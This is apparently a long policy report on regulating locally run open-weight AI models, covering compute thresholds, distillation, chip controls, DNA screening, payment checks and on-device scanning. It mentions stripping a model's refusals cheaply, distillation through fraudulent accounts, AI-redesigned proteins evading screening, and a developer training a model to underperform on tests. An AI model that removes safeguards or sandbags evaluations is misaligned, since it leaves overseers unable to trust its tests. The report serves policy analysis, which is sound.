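The rules on fine-tuning apply to very few of the people who modify open-weight models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model in the EU takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the dense 30-billion-parameter model, a third is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The $4,400 that Anthropic spent on removing GLM-5.3's refusals would pay for only 2 to 3 × 10²¹ at the rental prices given earlier, even if the chips ran at half their maximum speed. Removing a local model's safeguards could therefore take about 700 times as much compute as that and still fall below the limit.

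### The case for a cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is a poor measure of harm. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) propose using it only as an initial filter, to pick out models for regulators to look at. Tests of those models would then determine which safeguards each one needs.

Compute has practical advantages for that first step. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. It takes little work to calculate, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. Using less compute to avoid the law usually makes the model worse. Models trained with more compute also cost more to train, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them.

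Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the thresholds are meant for "anticipated" risks, which no model poses yet but a future one might. Such risks should appear first in the largest models. Regulators could set the threshold just above the compute used to train the existing generation, have developers test any model that exceeds it, and raise it if the tests find nothing dangerous. Without a threshold, developers would have to run thousands of evaluations on models that almost certainly pose no such risk, and small companies could least afford to do so.

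This defence works better for local models than it appears to. If a dangerous ability shows up in a frontier model months before it reaches a small one, testing the frontier model gives warning about both. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly argues that developers and others can use the interval to prepare safety practices and defences. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's exploit ability in April 2026 gave warning of what GLM-5.3 could do in August.

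But a warning places no duties on whoever later publishes the small model. Transformer deliberately leaves aside what to do once dangerous abilities "trickle down". Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, which they think other laws partly address.

### How loosely compute tracks danger

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, has argued that the link between compute and risk is too weak for thresholds to work well even for this purpose. Cohere's primer, which draws on her essay, argues that compute is an unreliable guide to ability, because better data, better designs and further training can all improve a model with little extra compute. It adds that ability is an unreliable guide to risk, which also depends on how people can use the model.

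There is good evidence that training after the main run can make a model much more capable while adding little to the compute total that triggers the law. Heim and Koessler cite research in which improvements made after the main run were worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A dense 30-billion-parameter model that gained that much would perform like one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and possibly the American one. Yet fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute as the main run, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they know of.

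Cohere's examples of small models beating large ones are less convincing. It notes that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, but this compares their sizes, not their training compute. A developer can train a small model on far more text, so the gap in compute may be much narrower than the gap in parameters.

The second part of the argument applies especially to local models. A model behind account checks and filters has the same training compute as an identical copy on someone's laptop, but only the laptop's owner can use the model without anyone noticing. The thresholds in all three laws don't reflect this difference.

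The level of capability that corresponds to a fixed compute threshold also rises over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, it would take about three years before a dense 30-billion-parameter model could match one trained with 10²⁶ operations. Local models have typically caught up with closed frontier models faster than that, in 5 to 15 months. Distillation probably explains part of the difference, because it passes on a large model's ability without adding that model's training compute to the small one's total.

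Caputo also points out that models now improve by reasoning for longer when they answer. This reasoning happens after training, so it doesn't count towards the thresholds. Qwen3.8-27B gets its high scores this way, and its user decides how long to let it run. Caputo was writing in early 2025, when he thought larger training runs might soon stop helping much, but his point about reasoning holds even if they still help.

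### Why lowering the thresholds doesn't work

Lowering the thresholds enough to cover the mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters would also bring in much smaller models. That model took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and so did one of the European Commission's examples, a language model with 1 billion parameters. No compute threshold can therefore cover the first and leave out the second, which takes up about half a gigabyte at 4 bits and runs on almost any phone.

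Regulators would also have far more models to examine than they can handle. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the EU's threshold instead, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. They thought it should cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10²⁵ already covered older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Raising the threshold makes sense if regulators want to watch the frontier, but it would leave local models even further below it.

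Limiting the compute that people use to run models wouldn't work either. Puri compared the harmful campaigns in his simulation with five ordinary uses of AI. The figures below for the two campaigns are estimates based on his ranges for model size and amount of text, assuming two operations per parameter per token.

| Task | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10–100 |
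| Screening a day's email for phishing at a 1,000-person organisation | 100–1,000 |
| **Writing the emails for a fraud campaign** | 1,000–750,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of self-driving | 10,000–100,000 |
| **Writing the posts for a bot network** | 10,000–600,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
| Training a recommendation engine | 1–10 million |

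Any compute limit low enough to stop the fraud would also stop ordinary research and business. The campaigns overlap in compute with the protein research and the self-driving car, and the recommendation engine needs more than both. Puri goes further and writes that each ordinary task needs more compute than all of the campaigns, but by his own inputs the two smallest tasks need less than either text campaign.

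This comparison is about running models, so it isn't direct evidence about thresholds for training them. But the two arguments support a similar conclusion, that the number of operations can't be used to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones at the scale of a home computer.

### Other ways to decide which models to check

Suppose a developer is about to publish a 30-billion-parameter model that writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview. Alternatives to a fixed compute threshold differ in whether they would cover this model and whom they would burden.

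| Trigger for safety duties | Would it catch the model? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ability tests for every model | Yes, if the tests are good | Cost to small developers |
| Size of the developer | Only if a large company made it | Misses small companies and people who modify models |
| Threshold that falls over time | Sometimes | Covers more harmless models every year |
| Distillation from a frontier model | Only if it was distilled and someone can show it | Hard to prove when the teacher belongs to a rival |
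| Use of sensitive training data | Probably not | Suits biology better than hacking |
| Case-by-case designation | Yes | Likely to come after release |

Ability tests address the danger most directly. Transformer's objection about cost is weaker for hacking than it used to be, since running AISI's short tasks on a small model should cost a few tens of dollars in computing. The objection is still strong for biology, where a good test may require experts or a laboratory. Puri warns that tests go out of date quickly and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them. Testers would also have to remove the model's refusals first.

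A rule based on the developer's size would cover Google, Meta and Alibaba, which make many of the best local models and can afford the testing. The American laws use revenue only to add duties for companies that have already trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, so legislators would have to extend the duties to every capable model that a large company publishes. Even then, a small company could take one of those models, train it further and publish the result.

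A falling threshold would need to drop as fast as algorithms improve. If the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP had halved every nine months since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, it would now be about 1.2 × 10²⁴. That would cover the dense 30-billion-parameter model, but it wouldn't cover the one with 3 billion active parameters until mid-2027.

Caputo suggests stricter rules for models trained on particular kinds of data, such as data chosen for biological research. This resembles the separate threshold for biological sequence data in the revoked executive order. Such a rule could cover a specialised biology model with little effort. It would do little to limit models that can write software exploits, because they learn much of that skill from ordinary code.

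The European Commission can already classify a model below the EU's threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and its scientific panel can alert it to candidates. Caputo doubts that case-by-case classification will replace the threshold in practice, because the regulator has limited staff and needs a clear way to decide where to look. A model that is months behind the frontier also may not count as equivalent to the most advanced models, even if it's dangerous.

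Erben and colleagues propose that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, to catch developers who understate it. The check could also help with the first problem by picking out small models that deserve a closer look, since a well-distilled local model would stand out in the same way. But benchmark results often appear on the day of release, when people can already download the weights, so developers would have to send the results to the regulator beforehand.

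The most practical option is probably to keep a cheap first filter but have it measure hacking ability instead of training compute. Developers of openly published models above 10²³ operations already have to produce a training-data summary for the EU. The EU could also require them to run a short set of automated hacking tests before publishing the weights, and reserve expensive evaluations for models that score highly. This would catch the model in the example however its developer had trained it, and most developers of harmless models would pay only for the short tests. It would still miss models from developers who ignore EU law, and abilities that someone else adds after release using less than a third of the original compute.

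## Where control is still possible once models run locally

A fraudster with a local model still has to reach a victim by phone and receive the money through an account. Steps like these are chokepoints, which a harmful use has to pass through and an identifiable party can control. They exist all along the path from training a model to causing harm with it. A check that stops 95% of the attempts reaching it achieves little if attackers can easily take another route.

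### The companies that train small models

Control is easiest before publication, when one company holds the only copy of the weights. Gomes reports that Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, and that users increasingly upload modified versions of existing ones. But the strongest small models come mostly from a few companies, such as Alibaba, Google and Meta.

A shortage of chips doesn't explain why there are so few developers. The dense 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation takes 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. About 1,500 H100s running at half their maximum speed could train it in 100 days, and renting them would cost roughly $9 million to $14 million. A model with 3 billion active parameters would cost a tenth as much. Failed runs, staff and later training add to the cost, but many companies and most governments could afford the total. Skill, data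 and a good teacher model are probably harder to get. Regulators could supervise today's developers fairly easily, but they can't rely on the group staying this small.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access based on safety tests. A developer would publish the weights only with credible evidence that it had dealt with the risks, and would otherwise restrict access. The main way around such a rule, according to the paper, is that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If only one country requires the tests, attackers can download a model from elsewhere, while that country's developers pay for the testing.

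Licence terms give even less control. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese users allegedly adapted its models for military purposes.

Liability could give developers a financial reason to be careful. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Gomes explains that it treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving the manufacturer was negligent. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but an open-weight model that is part of a commercial offering is not. A company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer.

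This would do little for most victims of a misused local model. They would have to find out which model the criminal used and convince a court that it was defective because a criminal could remove its safeguards. The directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who lost only money to a cloned voice would probably have no claim.

Sokhansanj suggests safe harbours, which protect developers from liability if they take specified precautions. These could encourage release tests without a general mandate, but only if developers would otherwise face a real risk of being sued.

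### Stopping rivals from copying closed models

Developers of closed models can try to cut off companies that train on those models' outputs without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. With fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, many accounts may not have looked unusual on their own. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed this traffic with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting exchanges, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

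In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies tell providers to look for accounts that are active around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. Providers can then check identities more strictly, limit the reasoning they show or quietly send suspected accounts to a weaker model. A legitimate customer sent to the weaker model by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

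Blocking accounts doesn't stop companies from buying logs of other people's legitimate conversations, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out. A small amount of text can also be useful for training. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes university researchers who turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. If Anthropic had blocked 99.9% of the 16 million exchanges, the remaining 16,000 would still have outnumbered those examples. A set that small can't pass on everything a frontier model can do, but it might pass on a particular skill.

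People also disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. A US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers' work said it is only one factor. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot denies distillation explains Kimi K3's gains.

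The US government promised a crackdown in April, as Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) reported. That month, House Republicans proposed a bill that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian offenders and consider sanctions against them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Distillation is legal, although it can break a provider's terms of use. By mid-October the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist for distillation, as Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

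Even perfectly enforced limits on distillation would only stop developers from distilling their rivals' closed models. They could still distil the open-weight GLM-5.3 or, like Meta, a closed model of their own. Such limits can therefore delay large open-weight models, but they do much less to delay the local models that follow.

### Hosting sites, app stores and the programs that run models

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites. One of them, Hugging Face, can remove a model or restrict access to it, and its rules ban sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. Removing or restricting models works best when a model has an obviously abusive purpose. A general model like Qwen3.8-27B breaks no such rule, because it can write business letters as well as phishing emails.

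People can also upload a removed model to another site. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news outlet 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a larger site.

Copying a model takes little effort. Meta's 16.8 GB version of Muse Glimmer downloads in about 22 minutes on a 100-megabit connection and fits on a cheap memory stick. Hosting sites can recognise exact copies of a banned file, but compressing the model differently produces a different file. A joint report from two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) warns that people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products, which makes it far harder to trace than a piece of equipment. Hosting sites could still stop listing models with their refusals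 removed, which would keep some casual users from finding them, though determined users would find them elsewhere.

Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run models without technical knowledge, and their makers could block a list of banned models. But Ollama's code is public, so anyone could publish a version without the block. Apple and Google can remove such programs from their phone app stores. This would affect phones, which run the weakest models, but laptop and desktop users could still install the programs from elsewhere.

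### Export controls on chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes rules issued on November 16 that also restrict remote access to these chips. According to VOA, the rules took effect three days later, and some foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies need permission by February 17, 2027, to continue.

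The rules could delay the release of large Chinese models. If Moonshot loses all access to overseas computing, its major releases could come more than a year apart, up from roughly six months now. Z.ai was expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the model is late, and a source told Reuters that the restrictions could push it into 2027. The rules had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the delay, so they are unlikely to be the only cause.

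Small models are much harder to stop with chip controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. If controls stopped 99% of a shipment that size, the remaining 8,800 chips, if as fast as H100s, could still train about six dense 30-billion-parameter models at once.

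Export controls also don't cover the chips in many ordinary computers. Puri points out that they don't restrict the MacBook chips he studied or either of the chips in his simulation of harmful campaigns. Once someone has published a small model, blocking shipments of data-centre chips doesn't affect the copies already on people's laptops.

### The "Open-Weight Paradox"

Gomes fears that restrictions will push users out of supervised services, and so proposes putting controls in the hardware, because chips are harder to copy than files.

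A simple calculation shows when a restriction would backfire. Suppose a monitored service stops a share *c* of the people who try to misuse it. If a government closes the service, a share *m* of all those people finds an unmonitored substitute that works equally well. The restriction makes misuse more common if:

*m* > 1 − *c*

If the service had been stopping 30% of misuse, closing it would do harm only if more than 70% of misusers switched. If it had been stopping 90%, the threshold would be 10%. Gomes' argument is therefore strongest when governments restrict well-monitored services.

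This argument is much weaker for downloads. Nobody monitors a local model, so *c* is zero, and *m* can't be greater than one. Making local models harder to get may fail to reduce misuse, but it can't push their users out of a supervised service, because they weren't using one. It could push some of them towards a hosted service, where monitoring would be better.

Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey supports the general point that people evade bans, but it doesn't show that restrictions drive them to local models, because employees who use a forbidden chatbot may be using a large company's monitored service.

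Gomes is more persuasive about who a ban would hurt. He cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that only 30 of them offer the chips used for AI. Small open-weight models give people elsewhere a way to use and adapt AI without depending on foreign companies. A ban would take that away, while a determined criminal might still find a copy.

### Whether hardware controls could reach a home computer

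Gomes' preferred hardware design, called FlexHEG, would put a tamper-resistant enclosure and a small processor into AI chips to enforce rules on their use. He proposes three rules to start with:

- Chips would keep a signed record of training runs above a compute threshold.
- Models trained with roughly frontier-level compute could run only in approved installations, to prevent unauthorised copies.
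- Chips would regularly prove that they were following the rules, and would lose some abilities if they failed to.

A chip could do some of this offline, using a licence that its owner has to renew.

The design could be useful in data centres, but it would miss most local models. The rule against unauthorised copies covers only models trained with about as much compute as frontier ones, and small models use far less. Gomes criticises the EU's law for relying on training compute, yet his own rules have a similar gap. A record of large training runs also wouldn't show what someone later did with the finished model.

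Secure areas inside existing processors, which hide a program's data from the rest of the machine, don't protect weights once they are published either. They can protect only weights that never leave them, and anyone can copy published weights.

Billions of phones and computers already in use have no FlexHEG processor. Gomes accepts a long transition and compares it to the phase-out of leaded petrol, in which old cars stayed on the road while new ones met stricter standards. If owners retired 15% of today's machines each year, half would still be in use after more than four years and a fifth after ten, which is far longer than the local lag. Unlike an old car, an old graphics card also in effect becomes more powerful as it ages.

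If the controls were built into new gaming cards and laptops, the chips would also need some way to recognise the model they were running, because AI models, games and photo editors all rely on similar arithmetic. The chips could accept only weights signed by an approved authority, but that would stop people from running models they had built or adapted themselves.

To guard against political abuse, Gomes wants to require several parties to approve any remote shutdown, log every action publicly, and have the rules expire unless someone renews them. These protections seem even more important for a personal computer than for a data centre.

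### Checking orders for DNA

Someone who has used a local model to plan a biological attack still needs biological material. One way to get it is to order custom synthetic DNA or RNA from a company that makes it. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the company screens an order by comparing the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking whether the customer seems suspicious. It then fills, delays or refuses the order. This screening doesn't depend on whether the customer used a local model, a closed one or a textbook.

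Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen voluntarily. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing the journal *Science*, describes a US policy announced on November 5, 2026. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check both orders and customers. The government is phasing in the policy over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

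The U.S. DNA screening policy doesn't apply to people without federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that Congress could extend it using legislation already drafted. The Senate and the House each have a bill on the subject. British screening guidance from 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed mandatory screening as part of its Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

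Gaps between countries' rules matter because an attacker can try more than one supplier. If each supplier had a 95% chance of refusing a dangerous order, the refusals were independent, and suppliers didn't warn one another, an attacker who tried 20 of them would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, so an American rule alone leaves attackers many other suppliers. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, because foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers.

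The US policy also has gaps at home. It requires screening only for DNA sequences of at least 50 base pairs. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that someone could split an order among several companies. The policy doesn't cover existing benchtop machines, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that people can alter pathogens without ordering new DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to run much of the system without enough extra money.

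AI can also help people get around the checks. A 2025 study found that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could evade screening software in computer-based tests (Hindustan Times, *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*). The researchers didn't show that the proteins would be dangerous, and screening companies shipped fixes before the study appeared. A longer-term answer is to screen for what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. A US standard would make this change on October 13, but the promised guidance was still missing on October 2, according to Ram (2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

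Border inspections are another possible barrier, though a less dependable one. US border agents can seize suspicious material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

Despite these gaps, refusing a DNA order after screening keeps the material from that customer, whereas removing a model file from one website leaves every existing copy intact. Suppliers and research institutions bear most of the screening costs, and honest customers face some delays.

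### Phone calls and bank transfers

A fraudster with a cloned voice still has to get a call through and persuade the victim to pay. Phone companies can check whether callers are entitled to use the numbers they display, and can block numbers that make suspiciously many calls. But a fraudster can call from a genuine account or through a messaging app, and the phone company may be unable to tell that the voice is fake.

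Banks control a later step in a scam, the payment. They can delay a large payment to a new recipient, check that the recipient's name matches the account, or freeze an account that receives money from several victims. They can do all of this without detecting whether a scammer used AI. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use to collect money.

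Stricter checks also delay honest payments. If one payment in 10,000 were fraudulent, a check that caught 90% of the fraud but delayed 1% of honest payments would delay about 110 honest payments for every fraud it stopped. A bank could reduce this burden by checking only large payments to new recipients. Fraudsters can respond by asking for cryptocurrency, gift cards or transfers abroad, so banks, exchanges and shops all have to take part.

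Social platforms have a similar role in propaganda campaigns, because the people running a campaign have to open accounts and keep them active. A platform can look for accounts that register or post together without knowing which model wrote the text. Stricter identity checks would make accounts harder to get, but they would also expose dissidents and others who have good reason to stay anonymous.

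### Why network intrusion is harder to contain

A hacker can find a flaw, exploit it and steal data without ordering anything or asking a bank to approve a payment. The main controls belong to the owners of the target network, who can patch their software, limit what each account can do and watch for unusual activity. A few dozen major DNA suppliers could protect a whole country by checking orders, but every organisation has to secure its own network.

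Some companies are exposed even if they take security seriously. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is more direct evidence that an open-weight model was used in a serious attack than the "Black October" cases provide. But an attacker can also reach DeepSeek's models through a hosted service, so this isn't evidence that anyone ran one locally.

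Some intruders face financial controls later, when they demand a ransom or sell cryptocurrency. These controls do little to stop spies and saboteurs, who don't need money from their victims.

### How the chokepoints compare

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each chokepoint could reduce harm from local models if the responsible parties used it well.

| Chokepoint and who controls it | Pathogen misuse | Network intrusion | Voice fraud | Main way around it |
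|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release tests, by developers | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Use another developer's model |
| Distillation limits, by closed developers | Low | Some delay | None | Learn from a large open-weight model |
| Removing files, by hosting sites and app stores | Low | Low | Low | Copies on other sites |
| Chip controls, by governments and chipmakers | Some delay | Some delay | None | Existing consumer devices |
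| DNA screening, by suppliers | High if nearly all take part | None | None | Unscreened suppliers, other sources of material |
| Patching and access controls, by network owners | None | High on well-run networks | Low | Unpatched or badly run networks |
| Call and account checks, by phone companies and platforms | None | Low | Moderate | Genuine accounts, messaging apps |
| Payment checks, by banks and exchanges | Low | Moderate against theft and extortion | High for bank transfers | Cryptocurrency, gift cards, foreign accounts |

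Fake sexual images have even fewer chokepoints than these three harms. Websites can remove the images after someone posts them, but the victim may already have suffered harm. If the images never leave the computer, the only technical control left would be software that checks content on the device.

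## Safety checks on the user's own device

Software on the user's own device can catch some harmful images, including those a local model makes, but it works poorly on the text such a model reads and writes. Apple and Google already detect nudity on children's phones, and the UK government has promised a law that would make them go further. Neither the EU's proposals nor the UK's cover what someone types into a local model. A check on that text would flag many innocent people, and it would be easiest to avoid on the gaming PCs that run the best local models.

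### How a phone can check a photo

Client-side scanning software checks content on the user's device and blocks or reports matches. Governments became interested in it because of end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it. The company carrying the message can't check it, but software on the phone can check it before the phone encrypts it.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to recognise forbidden content. The first, perceptual hashing, turns an image into a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or re-saves the picture. Organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation supply fingerprints of confirmed abuse images, so a phone can hold the list without holding the images. The second uses a classifier, an AI model that scores how closely an item resembles its training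 examples. Unlike hashing, which finds only close copies of known images, a classifier can recognise new ones.

Either way, the process has the same steps:

1. A company chooses a matching method, and an outside organisation supplies the fingerprints or trains the classifier.
2. The company installs the result on every device through an ordinary software update.
3. Software on the device fingerprints or scores each item and compares the result with the list or with a cutoff.
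4. If the item matches, the software blocks it, warns the user, or alerts a parent, the company or the police.

Apple published the first concrete design in August 2021. It covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and looked only for known abuse images. The phone compared each photo's fingerprint with a scrambled list of the known images' fingerprints, using a technique called private set intersection. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary*, this let Apple learn about matches without learning anything about other photos, and the phone's owner never found out whether a photo matched. The phone then attached to each photo a "safety voucher" containing the encrypted result and a reduced copy of the image.

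Apple could not open any vouchers until an account had enough matches, initially about 30. Each matching voucher carried one share of a key, and Apple needed that many shares to rebuild the key, just as it takes two points to determine a line. Educated Guesswork, a blog, explains that once an account passed the threshold, Apple would check the images against the list again using a second, independent fingerprint, and then have a person look at them.

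Apple put the chance of its CSAM detection system wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion, according to *Apple’s CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021). It still postponed the system within about a month and later dropped it, as PhoneArena's *Proposal would force Apple and Google to block explicit images* notes.

### A thousand innocent flags a day

Apple needed the threshold because even a very accurate check makes many mistakes when it runs often enough. If phones make a billion checks a day and the software wrongly flags one innocent item in a million, it will flag 1,000 innocent items every day.

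Whether 1,000 is a lot depends on how many flags are correct. If *r* is the share of items that really are forbidden, *s* the share of those that the software catches, and *f* the share of innocent items that it flags by mistake, then:

share of flags that are correct = *r* × *s* ÷ (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

The table assumes a billion checks a day and software that catches 90% of forbidden items.

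| Forbidden items | Correct flags a day | Share correct, one false alarm per million | Share correct, one false alarm per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 1 in a million | 900 | 47% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100 million | 9 | 0.9% | 0.0009% |

The software is equally accurate in every row. The flags get less reliable only because forbidden items get rarer while the number of mistakes stays the same. Preparations for a biological attack would be far rarer than abuse images, so nearly every flag for them would be wrong.

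Requiring several matches makes false alarms much rarer when mistakes are independent. At a rate of one false match per million photos, someone with 20,000 innocent photos has about a one in 50 chance of at least one false match, a one in 5,000 chance of at least two, and a one in 760,000 chance of at least three. But mistakes often aren't independent. A parent with hundreds of similar beach photos could repeatedly trigger a poor classifier. The threshold would also have let someone with 29 known abuse images go unnoticed.

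Human reviewers can remove many of the remaining mistakes, but only by looking at private material, and they would have a lot of it to review. Abelson and colleagues point out that Facebook reported more than 20 million suspected cases of abuse imagery in one year, and that there are no proper statistics on what became of such reports.

### Who controls the list

*Bugs in our Pockets*, a paper by 14 specialists in security or cryptography, objects to client-side scanning mainly because it searches a person's device on someone else's behalf. Antivirus programs also examine everything on a computer, but they do so for its owner. This objection would remain even if the scanning software never made a mistake. The paper calls client-side scanning bulk interception and argues that the law should treat it like wiretapping.

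They argue that only policy stops a government from adding political material to a list of abuse images, and that a software update would be enough to extend the checks from photos to text. Users can't inspect the list, because it consists of fingerprints that its curators keep secret. Spies and criminals would have a strong reason to corrupt the organisation that compiles it. If a classifier is stored on every phone, an attacker might also be able to extract some of the images used to train it.

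Events since 2021 only partly support the warning about expansion. Britain moved from a plan for children's phones in June 2026 to a campaign covering everyone's devices in November. But the campaign still targets child abuse imagery, and the EU has narrowed its plans since 2021.

The objection is especially strong for local AI. Abelson and colleagues note that scanning could extend even to notes that people write for themselves and never send. A conversation with a local model is much like such a note, and privacy is one of the main reasons people use local models.

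### Europe narrows its plans

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse, which opponents soon called "Chat Control". Under the proposal, authorities could order a messaging service to scan its users' content, even if it was end-to-end encrypted. Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that the member states considered scanning on users' devices with their consent but never agreed. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired their negotiations, proposed dropping compulsory scanning orders.

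A temporary exemption from EU privacy law, in force since 2021, let companies scan messages voluntarily. It expired on April 3, 2026, after the European Parliament rejected an extension by a single vote. The EU restored it in July, and it runs until April 2028. The restored exemption doesn't cover end-to-end encrypted messages, and Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* says that this rules out client-side scanning, which the old version allowed.

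The permanent rules were still unsettled on December 1, 2026, and the negotiators had scheduled their next session for December 8. They had provisionally agreed in June to leave out encrypted content, according to leaked documents published in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026). *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that at least nine countries want companies to be free to search unencrypted messages for grooming and for known and new images of child sexual abuse. The Parliament wants to allow searches only of particular suspects and only with a judge's permission, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026).

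None of these versions would apply to a local model. The proposal covers hosting companies, messaging services and app stores, and someone who runs a model at home uses at most an app store.

### Britain turns to the device

British law has a similar limit. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, order social media, messaging and search services to use approved technology to look for terrorist content and child abuse material. Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025) predicts that this technology will be a form of client-side scanning. Ofcom can't use the power until it has a scheme for approving products, and its *Annual Report on Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2026) describes its work during 2025 as preparatory. The government published the accuracy standards for these products in September 2026.

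The newer British plan would work without any online service. In June 2026 the government gave Apple and Google three months to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on phones and tablets. The government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* says the device should block the image without collecting any data, and that adults could lift the block by proving their age. Existing checks don't cover the camera, search or most messaging apps. iOS 26.1, for example, filters images for users aged 13 to 17 only in Messages, FaceTime and AirDrop, and older teenagers can view a blocked image after a warning.

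Both companies offered improvements. In September, Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy told Parliament that these were not enough and promised legislation (*Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*). She hadn't decided which devices the law would cover, according to The Straits Times' *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids’ devices* (2026).

In November, the charity International Justice Mission asked for much more. Its white paper calls for every phone, tablet and laptop, including those of adults, to block child sexual abuse material, according to LBC's *Block child sex abuse images on all devices sold in Britain*. *Großbritannien plant verpflichtende Bildkontrolle auf Handys* reports that the plan explicitly includes computer-generated images and would stop people from making or viewing them. The plan does not specify how accurate the software must be or what happens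 when it is wrong. LBC's *Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones* quotes Nandy as saying on December 1 that ministers were "actively looking at" the idea for smartphones.

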